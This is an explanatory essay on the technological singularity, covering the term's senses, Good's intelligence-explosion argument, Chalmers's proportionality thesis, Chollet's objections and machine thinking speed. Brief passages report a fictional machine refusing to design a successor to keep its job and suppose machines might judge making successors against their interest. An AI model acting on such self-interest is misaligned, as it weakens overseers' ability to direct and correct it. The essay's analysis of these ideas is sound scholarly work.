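# The Technological Singularity: Speed, Retention and Acquisition of Knowledge in the Intelligence-Explosion Argument

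## What "technological singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change starts to happen faster than people can understand it. The best-known reason to expect one is the intelligence explosion, a process in which machines design more capable machines, which design still more capable ones. People have discussed some version of the idea since the 1950s, and the word now has at least five senses, only some of which require superhuman machines. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another, so it helps to distinguish them before asking whether any of them is true.

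### Five senses of one word

The oldest sense comes from Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, about the ever faster progress of technology and how it was changing human life. Ulam wrote that history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. This single sentence in a long memoir is about acceleration in general and doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam didn't make clear which of the two men chose the word, though later writers have credited von Neumann.

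Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made machines central to the idea of a singularity. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the *Omni* passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the center of a black hole once people create intelligences greater than their own. Part of his evidence was that writers could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war in between held progress back.

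In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He held that it had to be caused by greater-than-human intelligence, which could come from computers, networks that "wake up", people closely linked to computers, or biology. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, which Vinge believed would only bring more technical riches than anyone could absorb. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

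The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period that a long trend leads up to. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see something like twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of its first years. This growth stays finite, but it looks vertical to anyone who hasn't merged with the technology, which Kurzweil expects most people to do. The main historical evidence is a set of charts on which the gaps between milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, shrink steadily. To answer the charge of picking convenient events, Kurzweil combines fifteen lists from different compilers. This is a weaker answer than it seems, because all fifteen compilers look back from roughly the same moment, and people remember the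 recent past in finer detail.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". His argument depends on this mechanism, whereas a trend line can keep rising for many reasons.

Mathematicians first used the word "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. An exponential curve never does this, however steep it gets, because its value is finite on every date. A quantity can become infinite on a particular date only if its growth speeds up so sharply that it doubles infinitely many times in a finite period.

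*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) recounts a famous example of such a curve. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of humans would become infinite around late 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. When it came, the world had about 8.3 billion people, the figure given in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The curve had described the past well, but population then stopped following it. An infinity in a model like this is mostly a sign that the model will fail at some point before the date. The arguments of Vinge, Kurzweil and Good don't need anything to become literally infinite.

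### Where the senses conflict

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, divided thinking about the singularity into three schools and described a modest "core" claim and a "strong" claim for each.

- **Accelerating Change**, Kurzweil's school, has as its core claim that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions with fair precision.
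- **Event Horizon** is Vinge's. At its core is the thought that minds better than ours would make the future different in kind. In the strong form, that future is absolutely unpredictable: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue.
- **Intelligence Explosion** belongs to Good and to Yudkowsky. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in almost every field, before it meets physical limits.

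The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will have in 2099. On the strong Event Horizon view, nobody can make that forecast. On the strong Intelligence Explosion view, the forecast is far too slow, because the minds doing the research will no longer run at the speed of neurons. The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion views also conflict with each other, since a rapid climb to the physical limits is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

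Absolute unpredictability seems the hardest of the strong claims to defend. People can be quite confident about a result without knowing how it will come about. For example, a weak chess player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still bet on it to win. Kurzweil similarly finds it difficult but not impossible to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

Individual writers also don't fit neatly into one school. Yudkowsky places Vinge in the Event Horizon school, but Vinge also expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", which is Good's argument. Vinge's 1993 paper describes the essence of the singularity as superhumanity at one point and as the "intellectual runaway" at another. Kurzweil, who argues from trends, also describes machines redesigning themselves in an ever faster cycle. So knowing which writer's "singularity"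 is meant doesn't settle which claim is being made.

The black hole metaphor has also been used in different senses. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who is skeptical of the whole scenario, points out in *Will AI kill us all* (2026) that Elon Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity" in February 2025, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said a few months later that we were past it. They used the event horizon to mean a point of no return, whereas Vinge used the black hole to mean something you can't see into. These meanings are separate, because a process could be unstoppable but foreseeable, or opaque but easy to halt.

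### Speed, retention and acquisition

All these senses, apart from von Neumann's and the mathematical one, involve machines that outdo people, which could mean in speed, retention or acquisition of knowledge. *Speed* is how much thinking a mind does per unit of outside time, which limits how many medical papers a doctor can get through in an evening. *Retention* is how much of what a mind has learned it keeps and can recall when needed. The doctor will have forgotten most of those papers by next year. *Acquisition* is how fast, and from how much evidence, a mind gains knowledge that is new to it or new to everyone. For example, the doctor must see some number of cases before she can recognize a rare disease, or before she notices one that nobody has described.

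A machine can do better than a doctor on one of speed, retention and acquisition of knowledge, and worse on another. A searchable archive, for example, retains every paper perfectly but doesn't acquire new knowledge from them.

This three-part division is an analytical aid, not a standard definition of intelligence or of the singularity. A better-known scheme comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

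Both schemes include speed. The three-part division has no separate category for Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Many minds running at once count toward speed because they do more thinking per day, but only to the extent that the job can be divided among them. In the reading-group summary's example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Retention and acquisition are closer to what Bostrom treats as advantages of digital minds, such as better memory and the ability to share memories, than to forms of superintelligence.

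Quality is harder to fit into this scheme, because a mind that is faster, remembers more and learns more from less may still be unable to have thoughts no human could have. Acquisition comes closest, since finding what nobody knows sometimes takes a new kind of idea, but the fit is imperfect. Vinge thought this gap mattered a great deal. He called a human-equivalent mind that only ran faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living.

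Bostrom answers that any one of the forms could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, calls this an odd conclusion to draw about a mind that is merely very fast. The dog example illustrates this doubt, but it may be a poor test of Bostrom's claim because dogs do no research on minds at any speed. People do, and they have already built machines that outperform them at many things, so a sped-up human researcher would already be past whatever threshold the dog fails to cross. Bostrom's claim is fairly plausible for a system that can already do good research, but there is little reason to believe it of other systems.

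### How a present AI model holds what it knows

The meaning of these three words for a machine depends on where the machine keeps its knowledge. Today's leading chatbots and coding agents run on large language models. Such a model is a neural network, a very long series of calculations whose output depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights.

Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts text well, which requires learning a great deal about what the text describes. Further rounds of training reward it for good answers or for code that works. Nobody enters the facts by hand, and they aren't stored as entries that someone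 could look up in a database. The date of a battle and the ability to fix a bug are both spread across the same weights.

The weights normally stay fixed after training. A user's question, and any documents or records of earlier work included with it, go into the context window, which holds all the text the model can work with at one time. The model can use anything in the window, including facts that weren't in its training data, but reading this text doesn't change the weights. A new session starts without that information unless someone saved notes and supplies them again, or the developer trains the model further.

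A trained model's weights are a file that a developer can copy exactly. With enough hardware, thousands of copies can run at once, each with its own context window. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to Klainerman, the effort used as many as 10,000 AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) working in tandem. Every copy of a model starts with everything the original learned in training, whereas a university cannot copy one professor's knowledge into another. Anything a copy learns while working stays in its context window until the copy passes it on as text or a developer trains it into the weights.

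### From a lead to a runaway

An intelligence explosion is a process, not just the state of a machine being ahead of every human on speed, retention and acquisition at once. That state could last for a long time without setting off an explosion. This has already happened on a small scale. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. It became vastly better at both than the engineers who made it, but no better at making programs like itself.

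Getting from the lead to runaway growth requires two more assumptions. One is *portability*, meaning that knowledge gained in one system or field can be used in another, fairly completely and with reasonable effort. AlphaZero's mastery of Go was no help with AI research. Even a machine that excels at AI research must pass its findings to its copies and successors, or each generation starts over.

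The other assumption, about *self-improvement*, is that each advance makes further advances easier by enough to offset any increase in the difficulty of the remaining problems. Yudkowsky describes this as a chain reaction in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single initial improvement leads to about ten in all and the chain dies out. If it is 1.1, the chain keeps growing until something outside it stops it. Speed alone doesn't raise the average above one, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster but still averages 0.9 will only reach the end of the chain a thousand times sooner.

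Klainerman emphasizes this gap. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, has proposed improvements to algorithms used in training its own underlying language model, and Klainerman accepts that such systems improve parts of the machinery they learn with. But chemists can make many components of a living cell and still can't assemble one that sustains itself. On this view, improving components under human direction is radically different from creating a process that keeps itself going.

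That is a fair warning against inferring the whole from the parts. But Klainerman's condition is stricter than an intelligence explosion requires, at least early on. He wants a system that improves itself without continuing human intervention, but a feedback loop can speed up with people still involved, as long as the machines' work keeps making the next round faster. For the same reason, the loop can start before any machine is best at everything. A system that forgets too much or learns too slowly might still be good enough at AI research to help fix those faults.

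## The intelligence-explosion argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good published the argument for an intelligence explosion twice. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM research lecture, Good wrote that once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile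 enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The core of this takes Good two sentences. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any person.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer still, and so is every later generation.
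5. The improvements don't shrink so fast that the series stalls.
6. Somebody, or some machine, keeps turning the designs into working machines, quickly enough for the result to count as an explosion.

Good more or less states the first three and leaves the rest to the reader.

Good's inference that the first ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself is valid. People designed the first machine, so it is one of the machines that people can design. If its best design is better than anything people can design, that design is also better than the machine itself. This reasoning doesn't apply to the successor, because people didn't design it. The definition guarantees only that the successor can design better machines than people can, and it could do that without being able to design a machine better than itself. To continue the series, Good needs the further premise that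 greater intelligence brings greater design ability every time.

Good considered whether a machine would agree to design a better one. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job, but he answers that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

The 1959 version is in one respect the better argument, because it requires only a machine that is good enough at design, rather than one that surpasses everyone at everything. In 1959 Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He wanted people to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers partly because this would lengthen the transition and give them a chance to adapt.

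### The machine Good had in mind

The 1965 paper covers the machine in much more detail than the explosion, and it touches on speed, retention and acquisition. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate about a million times the brain's, but he didn't conclude that they would think a million times faster. By the estimate he used, which is well below modern counts, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, and it did far more at once than any computer of the time could. He therefore thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", perhaps with tiny radio transmitters connecting its artificial neurons. He wasn't certain of this, because the brain needs redundancy to cope with unreliable neurons, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

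On retention, Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, or nearly four hundred a day over seventy years. Computers could already store that much, but he was impressed by human recall, the ability to find the relevant item among millions when something calls for it. He explained this partly by saying that people store meanings and forget the wording. If each proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, a number Good called a pure guess, a mind that stores only the meaning needs a hundredth of the space for propositions and a ten-thousandth of the space for links between pairs of them.

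The machine would acquire knowledge much as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement from an instructor. It would need fluent ordinary language so that the instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor. Teaching people through language also limits the portability of the machine's knowledge, because it can pass on its discoveries only as fast as people can take them in.

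Much of this description has held up well, though not the part about radio transmitters. Today's leading models are large neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware, learn partly from rewards and are fluent in ordinary language.

### Ultraintelligence at double the cost

Good also had to explain how to get from a machine as intelligent as a person to one far more intelligent than anyone. He did so in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

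Good gave no calculation, and his guess looks weak if the extra money only buys more neurons. He put the cost of simulating all the neurons of a brain at around a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial neuron, so doubling the budget would buy twice as many. His own paper cites an estimate that is awkward for the guess, that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and he jokes that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent.

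Spending the money on a second machine may not help much either. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters.

The guess is more reasonable as a claim about where humans sit on the scale. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's, and that all humans run on nearly the same design. If slight variations on that design separate Einstein from everyone else, human level is an unlikely ceiling, and a second hundred billion dollars might do a lot if spent on better organization. That makes a machine somewhat above the best humans plausible. Good's definition requires a much bigger jump, to a machine that far surpasses all of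 them at everything.

### Vinge's shorter and shorter generations

Good's argument has no time scale, so each generation could take a week or a century. Vinge added one in 1993, arguing that greater intelligence speeds up all progress, including the creation of its successors.

Vinge draws an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds would leave people behind as people left animals behind.

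People have already outpaced natural selection, which is a good reason to think that a faster way of searching for solutions can overtake a slower one. It is weaker evidence for ever shorter generations, because people did this without first redesigning their own brains. The precedent is for one large jump rather than a series. Also, a test in the head is only as good as the tester's knowledge of the world. A chemist who isn't sure how two compounds will react has to go to the lab, however fast she thinks. The speedup should be largest where a machine can check its answer by computation alone, as in mathematics and much of programming.

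Vinge also doubted that anyone could halt advances in automation. He thought every advance brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. Nobody built one in that time, which counts against Good's judgment of how hard the problem was. It weakens his argument less, because the argument concerns what would happen once such a machine existed.

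Vinge's window, from 2005 to 2030, has four years left as of December 2026. AI systems have now solved famous problems in mathematics, but no machine yet outdoes people at all intellectual work. Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and he openly described how the forecast could fail. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers could be short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years.

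### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

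- **Equivalence:** There will be AI before long.
- **Extension:** If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- **Amplification:** If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. The timing is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He measures intelligence purely by behavior, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious.

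Chalmers has two arguments for equivalence. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers demoted the evolutionary argument to a supporting role after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a problem with it. Intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, and we would see that it had evolved on our planet either way, because only intelligent creatures can ask how likely it was.

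The case for extension depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way of producing human-level intelligence, isn't extendible because, as he observes, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and with machine learning they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

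AI came by way of machine learning, which helps Chalmers's case for extension. A system that learns from people might still level off near the best of them, but the game of Go is an encouraging precedent. The first AlphaGo learned from a large record of human games. Less than two years later, as Yudkowsky recounts, AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played against itself for three days and ended up far above any human. The rules of Go settle who won, which isn't true of most work. Still, extension requires only one modest step past the best human.

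### The proportionality thesis

Getting from AI+ to AI++ takes many steps. For these, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It stands in for the premises Good left out about later generations and the size of their improvements.

Let G be a system's level of some ability, and let G′ be the highest level of G in any system it could create. Suppose people are at level G₀ and can create a machine at a higher level, G₁, and let *d* be the ratio G₁/G₀. If the thesis holds, a system with *d* times as much G also has at least *d* times as much G′. The machine can therefore create a successor at level *d* × G₁ or higher, the successor can do the same, and after *n* generations the level is at least *d*ⁿ times the human one. If each generation gains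 10 percent, so that *d* is 1.1, it takes 49 generations to pass 100 times the human level, which Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for superintelligence.

Chalmers describes one way the thesis could fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the human level.

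The outcome depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. Every series in the table starts with a 10 percent gain, and the gains compound.

| Size of successive gains | Highest level ever reached (human = 1) | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: 10%, 10%, 10% … | No limit | 49 |
| Each 98% of the last: 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% … | About 130 | 144 |
| Each 90% of the last: 10%, 9%, 8.1% … | About 2.7 | Never |
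| Each half the last: 10%, 5%, 2.5% … | About 1.2 | Never |
| 10% divided by the generation number: 10%, 5%, 3.3% … | No limit | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |

The argument therefore doesn't need strict proportionality. If the gains shrink slowly enough, the series passes a hundredfold increase before it levels off. But a series without a limit isn't enough on its own. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that gains that shrink in proportion to 1/n still add up to infinity. In the last row of the table, however, such gains take some sixty billion billion generations to produce a hundredfold increase. Chalmers allows for part of this by requiring only that the thesis hold for one kind of system that people can build, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

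The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the series must improve on its creator by at least some fixed amount. That is correct, but McDermott's worry then becomes why there should always be a next machine in the series, and Chalmers accepts that this is the real question. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper focused on the thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

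His evidence for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in what gets designed. Alan Turing designed a computer, though he wasn't very different from the average human, who designs nothing of importance. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it shows only that a slightly better designer can produce a far better artifact. The thesis is about producing a better designer, and the computers of Turing's day couldn't design anything. The philosopher David Thorstad also finds the case for the thesis weak, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique.

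A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks illustrated the gap with a parody. A superteacher is one who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion", though nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain probably limits the whole process. An important difference is that a machine designer, unlike a teacher, can change the pupil's brain. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's argument convincing.

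Whether there is an explosion also depends on what is measured. A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy offers computer chess as a counterexample to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Over more than thirty years, computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially, but the Elo rating of the best programs, the usual measure of chess skill, rose almost linearly. If designing machines is like this, so that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then over a time T it grows roughly like T × log T, which is barely faster than linear and too slow for an explosion.

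However, Elo is already a compressed scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Steady growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The chess record therefore can't settle the matter. A better test is how much sooner the next improvement arrives because of the last one, since dates don't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence.

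### Where Chalmers thinks it could fail

Chalmers groups the possible obstacles into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Another would be a ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, which he finds unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the maximum. A third is that people might be just short of being able to create something smarter than themselves.

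Even if returns do diminish, Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. In the 2012 reply he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would certainly transform the world, but the proportionality thesis supports a different claim.

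Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows explosively isn't one that anybody cares about. Machines might keep getting better at writing programs that write programs without getting any better at medicine or keeping the peace. This is a real possibility if intelligence isn't a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's website, argues against assuming that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a line, and warns that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify conclusions about performance on others.

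Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on such a ranking. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to whatever else matters. The link can be indirect, since a machine that is very good at design but bad at diplomacy could still design a good diplomat. This is a clever repair, but it assumes that the machine could recognize a good diplomat, which seems harder than recognizing a good chess player.

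Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which keep an existing ability to create smarter machines from being used. A disaster or an energy shortage might stop the work, people might ban it, or the machines might decide that creating successors isn't in their interest. If the explosion fails, Chalmers thinks the most likely reason is lack of motivation. He isn't confident that it will fail, partly for the reason Vinge gave. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to prevent human-level AI, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

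### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, disputes Good and Chalmers's assumption that intelligence belongs to an individual mind and that a better design could improve it. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky quotes and answers point by point, Chollet argues that intelligence is situational. He says a human brain is specialized in the problem of being human, and might not survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He adds that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't get comparably exceptional power over the world. In a clip from the AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says his first objection to the explosion argument is that it relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

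Chollet's most abstract support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method does better than random chance across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and thinks it is no use for understanding the limits of AI.

Yudkowsky explains why with a coin of unknown bias. If it has come up heads M times and tails N times, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it is 5/6. A rule that always gives 73 percent is slightly better for a coin with that bias and worse for most others, while the estimate from Laplace's rule approaches the true bias whatever it is. A person is more general still, and will notice if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, whereas the estimate from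 Laplace's rule only approaches one third. None of the three beats guessing when averaged over every possible sequence, but only because nearly all possible sequences have no pattern. Chollet is wrong on this point because the real world is full of patterns, and in such a world some learners are more general than others.

Chollet's claim that minds need a body, an upbringing and a culture is much more plausible. But it implies only that a machine needs some experience, and the amount could be small. AlphaGo Zero learned without the vast store of past games and the good opponents that human players draw on. Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed embodiment and culture by saying that designers can build these in, by giving the machine a robot body or a society of other intelligent systems.

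On high-IQ people, Yudkowsky replies that variation among humans is a poor guide to what is possible. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that no human could walk on the Moon.

The strongest part of Chollet's case is about civilization. He argues that no individual human could build a human-level AI, and that if anyone does, it will be billions of people over many generations, with their books, computers and institutions. He therefore doubts that a single AI could build a better one. He says brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design, and he expects AIs to contribute to civilization as people do, while civilization goes on improving AI at about its usual pace.

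Yudkowsky finds this last claim startling. If AI researchers ran a thousand times faster but still had ordinary computers for their experiments, he argues, progress might be only fifty times faster, since they would spend a lot of time waiting for results, but it would hardly stay the same. Fifty is a guess, but it is hard to believe that the right number is one. Both men accept that things besides brains matter, so the dispute becomes one about how much. Yudkowsky's other examples, Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero, surpassed everything civilization had achieved at their games, but they are less helpful here because neither had to wait for an experiment or a new chip.

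Chollet's final argument is historical. He says self-improving loops are everywhere. Better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, and invested money earns more money to invest. But in practice bottlenecks appear, and progress is linear or levels off, with science as the clearest example. Yudkowsky answers that a glance at world GDP refutes this. GDP does show that such a loop can grow exponentially, but an economy that grows by the same few percent a year isn't exploding in the sense that Good and Vinge meant, so GDP isn't evidence for their view either. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress in science has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a unified machine to have the same trouble. That diagnosis matters a lot to the argument, and he leaves its defense for a longer discussion.

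*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) shares Chollet's view that intelligence is social ("No mind is an island") but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It declares that the explosion is already here, in people who work with AI and in groups of AI agents that have begun to multiply and collaborate. That is a much looser sense of "explosion" than Good's, but it exposes Chollet's assumption that the civilization doing the improving remains mostly human. Even if it takes a civilization to build a better AI, machines may come to do most of that civilization's research. If they do, they can supply the collaborators as well as the brains, and Chollet's slow collective loop could then run as fast as the machines and their experiments allow.

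## Speed: thinking faster than people

How fast machines could run Chollet's collective loop depends partly on their speed, the amount of thinking they do per unit of outside time. Saying that a machine thinks faster than a person may mean that its components switch faster, that it completes a single train of thought faster, or that many copies do more work together. The size of the machine's advantage differs greatly between these three senses.

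### Components, trains of thought and copies

A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip's clock ticks a few billion times a second, about ten million times faster. Good was making this kind of comparison when he expected pulse rates a million times the brain's. The chip's lead hasn't grown much lately. A chart in *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) shows processor clock rates leveling off from 2004, and computers have become more powerful since then mainly by doing more calculations at once.

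A single train of thought advances far more slowly than a processor's clock. A language model normally produces its answer token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it, so tokens per second is a reasonable measure of how fast one model thinks. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares models from many companies, lists this rate for leading models from autumn 2026. Some companies also sell faster service at a higher price. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard rate. The table converts these rates to words, at three-quarters of an English word per token, and compares them with typical human rates.

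| | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | – | 150 | 1 |
| Person reading silently | – | 240 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 67 | 3,000 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 89 | 4,000 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 94 | 4,200 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 |

At ordinary settings, the chip's ten-million-fold lead shrinks to less than thirtyfold. A chip running at two billion cycles a second uses about twenty million cycles for each token Claude Opus 5.5 writes. Each token takes an enormous number of calculations, and the hardware can do only some of them at the same time, whereas the brain's slow neurons all work at once.

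The rate also depends on who runs the model and how. Elsewhere, Artificial Analysis records GPT-6 Astra at 45 tokens a second, also at maximum effort. In June 2026, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) announced a service that runs a model with a trillion weights at over 1,000 tokens a second, about ten times the model's usual rate, for three times the price. So how much faster models are than people at present depends partly on how much speed customers will pay for.

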